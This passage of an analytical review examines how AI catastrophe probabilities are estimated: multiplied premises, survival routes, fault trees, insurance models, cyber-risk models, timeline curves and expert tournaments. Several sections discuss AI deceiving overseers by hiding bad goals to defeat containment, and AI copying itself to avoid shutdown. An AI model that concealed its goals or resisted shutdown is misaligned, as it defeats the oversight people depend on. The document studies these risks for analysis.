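½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.296

which is almost four times as high. Multiplication isn't to blame. The right answer comes out if each figure takes account of the steps before it, because every step that happens is a sign that this is the dangerous world.

| Step | Chance of being in the dangerous world, just before the step | Probability of the step, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
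| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

The reviews of Carlsmith show the same effect in practice. Nine reviewers gave a definite number for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six numbers and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. The second figure is higher because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were often pessimistic about others. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for both the difficulty of alignment and the loss of power, while Garfinkel and Thorstad gave low probabilities for both.

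Estimates like those in the table are hard to make. A forecaster who starts out giving every step a 60% chance has to write down 89% for the last one, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and that looks overconfident. Yudkowsky adds that people change their minds less over an imagined surprise than over a real one. The forecaster also has to know how the steps are connected. Reasoning about two worlds is easy when somebody has described them, but Carlsmith's reviewers had to work out for themselves what a trillion dollars of damage would imply about everything that came before it.

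A forecaster who ignores the connection between steps can also get an answer that is too high. If a destructive accident frightens governments into strict control of AI, the fourth premise makes the fifth less likely. Carlsmith expects some of this effect. Soares thinks people would fail to learn from the warning, as he believes they did with the coronavirus pandemic, and that an AI is unlikely to be able to do so much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this last point and said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise.

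Carlsmith still defended the method, however. Some claims do need many separate things to happen, such as his example that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess that prediction. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and that if a hidden cause connects several steps, that cause should become a premise itself. In the two-worlds example, the first premise would be "this is the dangerous world", and the remaining premises would then be easy to assess.

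Others doubted that the approach was a fallacy. The example Yudkowsky considered worst was Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out alternative routes because they were much less likely. He wanted more evidence on whether the approach works before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the discussion, who had competed in a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the approach all the time.

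That seems the right way to settle it, but the evidence is thin. Silver's prediction is one case, and Yudkowsky selected it after the surprising outcome. Kokotajlo, Soares and the superforecasters all gave totals above the product of their six figures. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their stated total was 1%. Yudkowsky would expect gaps in this direction. But the product of the medians need not equal the median total, Soares and Kokotajlo may have been counting routes outside the six premises, and nobody knows whether the products or the direct judgements are nearer the truth.

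### Multiplying the ways to survive

Carlsmith's argument for expecting a catastrophe depends on six premises. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead consider four main ways humanity might survive. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI, or people might ban it. If it does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable any system that tried. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the paper multiplies the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier ways having failed. It counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and covers thousands of years.

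| Attitude | Chance that each route works | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6% |
| Favours alignment | No powerful AI 10%, ban 20%, harmless goals 50%, oversight 40% | 22% |
| Favours a ban | No powerful AI 5%, ban 30%, harmless goals 20%, oversight 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 66% |

The strong optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's, at 99.99% compared with 34%.

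They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, because of either scientific barriers or a ban. To keep the total below 5%, you must also be at least 75% sure that humanity would survive if AI did become that powerful. This shows clearly how much a sceptic has to believe, but it doesn't prove the sceptic wrong. The long period covered by the estimate also matters, since a ban that would last until 2070 might not last for a thousand years.

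*AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, by the political commentator Hanania, uses almost the same arithmetic on behalf of the sceptics. He argues that people who expect doom have to be right about everything, so their opponents need only one good objection. He lists eight and gives each a probability that he says he made up. They include diminishing returns to intelligence (25%), alignment turning out to be easy (30%), AI research stalling for good (35%), AIs being benevolent by nature (10%), and people being mistaken about what intelligence is (35%). On these numbers, the chance that all eight fail is 12%.

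Hanania then gives a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the disaster even in theory, and another 40% that politics would get in the way. The chance that AI is such a threat and that people can do something about it is therefore 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%. His estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity is still 12%. Although his essay compares the fear of AI to science fiction, this estimate is higher than Carlsmith's original 5%, though unlike Carlsmith he sets no deadline.

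The 12% also depends on how Hanania divides the objections, as he admits. The objection that AIs will seek power only if somebody programs them to looks like a special case of the objection that alignment is easy. The objection that intelligence has diminishing returns is close to the objection that we are wrong about what intelligence is. If those two add nothing to the objections they resemble, the 12% rises to 22%. Hanania thinks a longer list would be more natural and would lower the number. But his objections may also fail together. If intelligence gives an enormous advantage, other AIs may be less able to keep a superintelligent AI in check, and it will have less reason to bargain with us. Multiplying the separate probabilities then understates the chance that all the objections fail, as it did in the two-worlds example.

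One of Hanania's readers used his method to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI could kill us in many ways and only one has to happen. With ten independent ways at 20% each, the chance of doom is 89%. Hanania gets the same figure for the chance that doomers are wrong if ten objections have a 20% chance each. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reader's argument as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which a long list of alternatives makes an outcome look likely.

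Soares also thinks that survival requires several things at once, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. He doesn't endorse any probabilities for these, but shows that moderate ones of 50%, 75% and 60% would leave humanity a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that the three conditions are probably not all necessary, since a less competent field might still solve an easy problem. Hanania's claim that any single objection is enough has a similar problem, since AI research could stall for good at a level that is already dangerous.

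Imagine someone who knows nothing about AI and answers 50% to every question. The lists alone then determine what this person believes.

| List | Chance of disaster if every item gets 50% |
| --- | --- |
| Hanania's eight objections | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues' four routes to survival | 6% |
| Carlsmith's three-step version | 12.5% |
| Soares's three conditions for survival | 87.5% |

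Real forecasters know more than this and can adjust their answers to the list they are given. But anyone who tends towards moderate probabilities will tend towards these figures. Cappelen and colleagues hope that a list of survival stories will make sceptics explain how humanity survives, while Hanania says the burden of proof is on whoever tells the elaborate story. The arithmetic doesn't show who is right. A useful check is to estimate the risk with two lists made by people who disagree. Any gap between the estimates suggests that at least one list is flawed. Both lists may still omit something, as the mechanics' fault trees did.

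### What the numbers add

Writing down numbers makes it harder to overlook how doubts about separate premises add up. A reader who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together a chance of about 12%.

Assigning a probability to each premise also helps people see what they disagree about. Without the numbers, the superforecasters and Carlsmith might have argued about whether anyone will build dangerous systems, which the superforecasters thought more likely than Carlsmith did, instead of whether people could contain the damage.

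These probabilities are not evidence about AI, however. Ball could fairly ask where Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment comes from. It comes from a few pages of verbal argument about training, testing and deception, and is a measure of how convincing Carlsmith finds them. Multiplying it by five other figures shows what follows from his opinions, and the result can be no better than they are. The reviewers all read the same report, yet their highest estimate was millions of times their lowest, so its arguments clearly leave a great deal to the reader's judgement. Carlsmith says that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, so most of these estimates would be difficult to score even in 2070.

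The premise-by-premise structure shows how much outside evidence should change the total. Proof that companies have strong incentives to build APS systems would raise Carlsmith's original total by only a quarter, from 5.1% to 6.4%, because he already gave that premise 80%. Proof that alignment is as hard as the third premise requires would raise the total to about 13%, and proof that alignment is easy would lower it to close to zero.

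## Formal models of catastrophe

A formal risk model calculates a probability or distribution of harm from stated inputs. Carlsmith's six premises form a very simple model, whose main weakness is that every input is an opinion. Scientists have sometimes relied far less on opinion, even when assessing a catastrophe that had never happened.

### A fear that physicists could calculate

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bombs worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one reaction, that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking it. The article also quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists concluded that such a chain reaction was unlikely,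 however hot the air became, because the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion.

The scientists could calculate how fast hot electrons radiate energy away. They didn't know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming a rate close to the highest that the size of the nuclei allows. They also assumed that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. Even then, the air would lose more energy than it gained. The margin became uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that much.

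This worked because the fear depended on a single condition, that the energy gains exceed the losses. The scientists knew what air is made of, and they had good reason to think that electrons in a burning atmosphere would radiate as other hot electrons do. Nobody knows of a similar condition that an AI would have to meet to take control, or of a law that certainly holds for both present AI and a superintelligence.

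Worst-case assumptions don't help assess the risk from superintelligence either. The physicists could assume the worst about nitrogen and still get a reassuring answer. Carlsmith's premises give certain disaster under the worst assumptions about each and no risk under the best.

The three scientists still asked for more research because their argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor, and by then several atomic bombs had exploded.

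### Trees of causes

Engineers at nuclear power stations often know how likely a pump or a valve is to fail, but they have seen very few meltdowns. A fault tree lets them use what they know about the parts to estimate the risk to the whole. It starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, which meet at two kinds of gate. At an AND gate, every cause must occur. At an OR gate, one is enough. If two causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, then

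AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p and q both at 10%, an AND gate gives 1% and an OR gate gives 19%.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Six conditions meet at AND gates near the top:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
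2. People build a "seed" AI that can begin the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nobody deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

These conditions resemble Carlsmith's list, but the tree continues below them and includes alternatives, which a single chain of premises leaves out. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan and running the result. Barrett and Baum also add branches for "other" possibilities in many places, though the experiments with cars that won't start suggest people would give those branches too little weight.

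They also show where someone could intervene. For instance, review boards might stop a dangerous project from building a seed AI, and safety research might make the fourth condition less likely.

The choice between AND and OR gates can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail "or" if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. In their next sentence, they write that both must fail, which fits their definition of containment because either safeguard would be enough if it worked. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment has a 25% chance of failing with an AND gate and a 75% chance with an OR gate.

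In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately label a gate "AND/OR?". It covers four kinds of safety measure that engineers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI changes. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether all four are necessary. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that this part of the defence fails is about 6% if one is enough and 94% if all four are necessary, and a survey of opinions about the individual measures could not settle which figure is right.

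Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy added some to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, a more optimistic AI researcher. They set the probabilities of the first, second and sixth conditions to 100% for convenience and estimated the others from the two men's writings. The last column shows the weight they gave Bostrom's position on each point, with the rest going to Goertzel's.

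| Condition | On Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI does not develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | Combined estimate: 25% |

Baum and colleagues say they made these estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also think 25% is probably too high, since it is based on the assumption that somebody builds a seed AI.

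The table is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. On containment, the two men disagree about whether an AI would learn to hide bad goals before people noticed them. Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's optimistic answer 90% of the weight, partly because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies, which is a weaker reason now. But reversing the weights raises the total only from 25% to 29%, because they assumed that learning to hide bad goals in time would change the chance of containment failing by just ten percentage points. For anyone who thinks successful deception would make containment almost hopeless, that assumption is the first one to change.

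The tree can also show that a precaution against one risk may increase another. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it easier to contain, but might also give it less opportunity to learn what people value. If confinement reduced the chance of containment failing from 50% to 40% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 50%, the two changes would cancel out.

### Writers and underwriters

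*Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three coauthors at Harvard, starts from the problem that people must think of a disaster before they can assign it a probability. The paper sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that no one has imagined. It warns against the "Lucretius problem", which is assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that could occur.

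The proposed remedy is for an agency to write a detailed story of a catastrophe and for insurance underwriters, who did not write it, to estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency then combines their answers with estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publishes the result, and commissions another story to repeat the process.

A compound Poisson process does the combining. This is a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss by time t is

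X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters up to that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cause an average loss of ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The full model adds small, continuous losses, but the exercise leaves those alone.

Suppose the agency writes three stories, and the underwriters return these invented figures:

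| Scenario | Expected number per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nerve agent on a subway | 0.01 | $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.02 | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.001 | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| Total | 0.031 | | $5.45 billion |

About 97 years out of 100 would pass without a disaster. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − e^(−0.31), or about 27%. The pandemic makes up 92% of the expected loss, although it is the rarest event and its frequency is the hardest to judge. If its true rate were ten times higher, the total expected loss would rise to about $50 billion a year.

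The paper proves that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk. If such an analyst has only a 20% chance of thinking of the pandemic, their estimate will on average leave out $4 billion of its $5 billion annual cost. But the proof measures this shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, so it assumes their figures are right on average, which is the main thing a sceptic would doubt.

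Separating the writers from the underwriters is a good idea, since people who invent a plot may grow attached to it. But the underwriters still read the plot, and that may raise their estimates, just as the forecasters in Istanbul gave a diplomatic break a higher probability when it came with a cause. An agency could check for this by giving some underwriters only the outcome.

The underwriters also need to know which risk they are pricing. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist gets a recipe for a nerve agent from an AI, makes five vials in a laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars on a February morning. The chance of that exact attack is practically zero. The underwriters need the chance of any attack of that general kind, so somebody has to decide how broad each category of attack should be. If the categories are too narrow, the total will miss most of the risk,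 and if they overlap, it will count some attacks twice.

Nobody appears to have tried the whole method on AI. The nearest real case is a US Treasury exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. Underwriters already know how to estimate losses from a described disaster, and the exercise didn't ask them for the probability of the attack.

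Carpenter and his coauthors acknowledge several other limits. Real attacks may come in clusters, whereas the simplest Poisson model assumes that one disaster does not make the next more likely. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret, because a hostile AI might avoid whatever people have imagined and prepared for. The model fits extinction especially badly because it assumes disasters can keep happening and somebody remains to bear the losses, so the method would be more useful for disasters that society survives.

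### Measured inputs and judged ones

*Dark Speculation* is one of several recent attempts to apply probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes fault trees, to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the field, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that nobody agrees on what it means.

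The methods of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) trace back to a 1975 study of reactor safety by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such studies assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is reasonable for a reactor but less so for a general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything and whose errors can look like correct answers. Under a newer framework, PRA for AI, assessors therefore search systematically through an AI's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting. They then sort each risk into a broad band and record their assumptions. This is less exact than a single probability, but it fits how much the assessors know.

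The most detailed numerical work concerns cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The models range from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states, and each multiplies four factors:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

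If 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 30, the success rate to 8% and the cost per success to $250,000, the damage rises to $72 million. That is 3.6 times as much, although no single factor has risen by more than 60%. An estimate that included only one of AI's effects would miss most of the increase.

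The inputs come from very different kinds of source.

| Input | Source |
| --- | --- |
| The four factors without AI | Past incidents and threat reports, adjusted by an expert reviewer |
| AI's hacking ability | Scores on two benchmarks, each with 40 tasks |
| How that ability changes each factor | Judgements by nine experts for one model, and by language models playing experts |
| Total damage | Computer simulation using all of the above |

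One benchmark measures performance on hacking puzzles, and the other on real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Someone still has to estimate how many more criminals will attack a hospital, because benchmark scores don't measure that. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success. Experts simulated by language models usually predicted smaller increases than the human experts did, and with more confidence, so using them instead of people would have made the risk look lower and the results more certain. Murray and colleagues also had to use the hacking benchmarks for steps such as deceiving an employee, because they found no suitable test of that skill.

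In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and publish them so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

Their task was still far easier than modelling a takeover by a superintelligence. Criminals attack companies every day, so there is a record of what happens without AI. Security specialists have catalogued the steps of an attack, and money gives a common measure of the harm. If a model predicts that ransomware losses will double next year, the actual losses will be evidence for or against it. A takeover has no baseline or agreed list of steps, and its outcome could be observed only once.

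The narrower models miss some risks for the same reason. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had often occurred before and removed those they considered unrealistic. That makes sense for estimating cybercrime, but it would exclude almost everything that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A reassuring result from such a model would therefore be very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Dates from a curve

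A model can also make a guess look like a measurement. *AI 2027* came with a forecasting model that estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers, so the model concerned the story's timing and not the risk of extinction. One part of it started from the length of programming task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In some simulation runs this length doubled at a steady pace, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

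In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. Its central complaint was that the accelerating curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the result. A short calculation shows how. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 10T, however large n is. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in 45 months.

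| Doublings needed | Steady pace | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |

Ten extra doublings make the required task about a thousand times longer. Going from 20 to 30 doublings delays the forecast date by nearly four years at a steady pace, but by less than four months on the accelerating curve. On that curve, the date depends little on how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become. A simulation can vary those two inputs thousands of times and produce a smooth distribution of dates, but most of the dates will still fall close together because of the curve.

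The modelers replied that acceleration was plausible. They argued that someone who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one, and that if an AI is to surpass people at tasks of every length, its progress must at some point outpace a steady curve. They also accepted some of titotal's corrections. In December 2025 they released a rebuilt model that put full automation of programming a few years later than the original had.

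The change of several years shows that the original graph was much more precise than the knowledge behind it. The later date isn't necessarily better, because the new model has its own assumptions. Publishing the model made the problem easier to find. If the team had announced only a date, titotal could have called it unfounded but could not have identified the assumption that produced it.

### When the argument itself is wrong

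Every result so far is conditional on the model being right. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), *Probing the Improbable*, three researchers at Oxford explain how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it gives one in a billion. You think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error, and a one in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

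P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The answer is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both unknowns and get about one in a million. A more exact calculation in the report would change neither answer. Only a better check of the argument, or a reason to think the world would be safe even if the argument failed, could lower the estimate much.

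Assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

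Particle colliders offer an example closer to human extinction. Before one opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. They relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but the original report could not have shown that.

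Some probability estimates are so small that they are almost uninformative. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider put the odds of a black hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure is justified as an overall probability only if the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is wrong, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

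The same formula applies to arguments about superintelligence, whether they predict safety or doom. The second and third columns here are invented.

| What the argument implies | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 20% | 92% |

A moderate estimate barely changes. The sceptic's risk becomes 1,000 times larger, and most of it now comes from the chance that the sceptic has made a mistake. The pessimist's risk falls only from 99.5% to 91.5%, but the chance of survival is now 17 times what the argument implied. With these figures, someone who wants to keep the overall risk above 99% must be more than 99% sure that the argument is sound. Such confidence is very hard to defend when the argument has five disputed premises and no experiment tests its conclusion directly.

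The hardest input to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what it should be. If a proof that dropping a pencil is safe turned out to be flawed, that would be no reason to fear pencils, because nobody knows a way for a pencil to destroy the world. People have described several ways superintelligence could do so, and a failed argument for its safety should therefore leave more concern.

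A second argument can make a conclusion less dependent on the first. Physicists gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. Several theories imply that such tiny black holes would vanish at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then natural collisions should already have produced dangerous ones that the Earth would have trapped. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Arguments for the safety of a superintelligence may not be independent, since an AI that hid its goals could undermine several at once.

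## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and personal estimates

Ord and colleagues' formula requires a figure for the risk that remains when an argument fails. No model supplies that figure, so it has to come from somebody's judgement. Since 2016 researchers have asked the public, forecasters with good records, and thousands of AI scientists about AI catastrophe. Groups of well-informed people have given median estimates for this century ranging from 0.1% to 25%.

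### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. For one question, they had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the same as in 2022.

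Other questions asked about extinction directly, and different researchers answered each version.

| What might cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median |
| --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the outcome in the last row can't be more probable than the one in the first. Its median estimate was still twice as high, much as the forecasters in Istanbul thought a diplomatic break more likely when the scenario included a cause. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave the outcome at least a 10% chance.

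Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* tied the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as being as serious a threat as nuclear weapons. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But they could compare only traits they could look up, so they could not check whether worry about AI affected who replied.

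Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to predict its effects. In a passage Shendruk quotes, Grace and colleagues admit to signs that these experts "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". The figures are getting old. When a forum user asked for newer ones in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon.

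### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more careful answers from people with more time. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made predictions, explained them in writing, and argued in teams. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, helped organise it. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians for AI. A catastrophe meant that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

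| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times theirs for 2100. Disagreement about when AI will become powerful explains only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

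Superforecasters treated AI risk as a priority despite giving it a low probability. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But when FRI asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, both groups gave AI the largest share.

In 2022, FRI could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if everyone tries to find the truth, the best guess about other people's careful answers is one's own careful answer. Participants who did well at this gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of experts, a group of five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for all the experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because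 they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have discussed forecasting together for years, so their higher scores may reflect how well they know each other.

The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

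Another reader pointed to a result in the institute's separate survey of the public. People who gave their answers as odds ("1 in …") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The odds version seems to have included examples of very rare events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An FRI employee expected a much smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an answer by a factor of a thousand.

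### Why neither side moved

Participants in the tournament argued for four months, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is due for decades. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Their explanation fits the data, but so does a simpler one. Someone who thinks that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, and that superintelligence is decades away, will make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones.

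In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people whom it chose because they disagreed. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven were "concerned" domain experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

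| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

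Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. They agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century but disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast. The sceptics expected the world to go on changing slowly, as it usually has, and expected killing every human to remain difficult. The concerned participants saw a precedent in the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought unreliable for predicting the future.

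The last row matters when comparing p(doom) figures. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 167 for this century but were close for the next thousand years, although severe harm in the thousand-year question included large falls in population or well-being short of extinction. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about when the harm would happen.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

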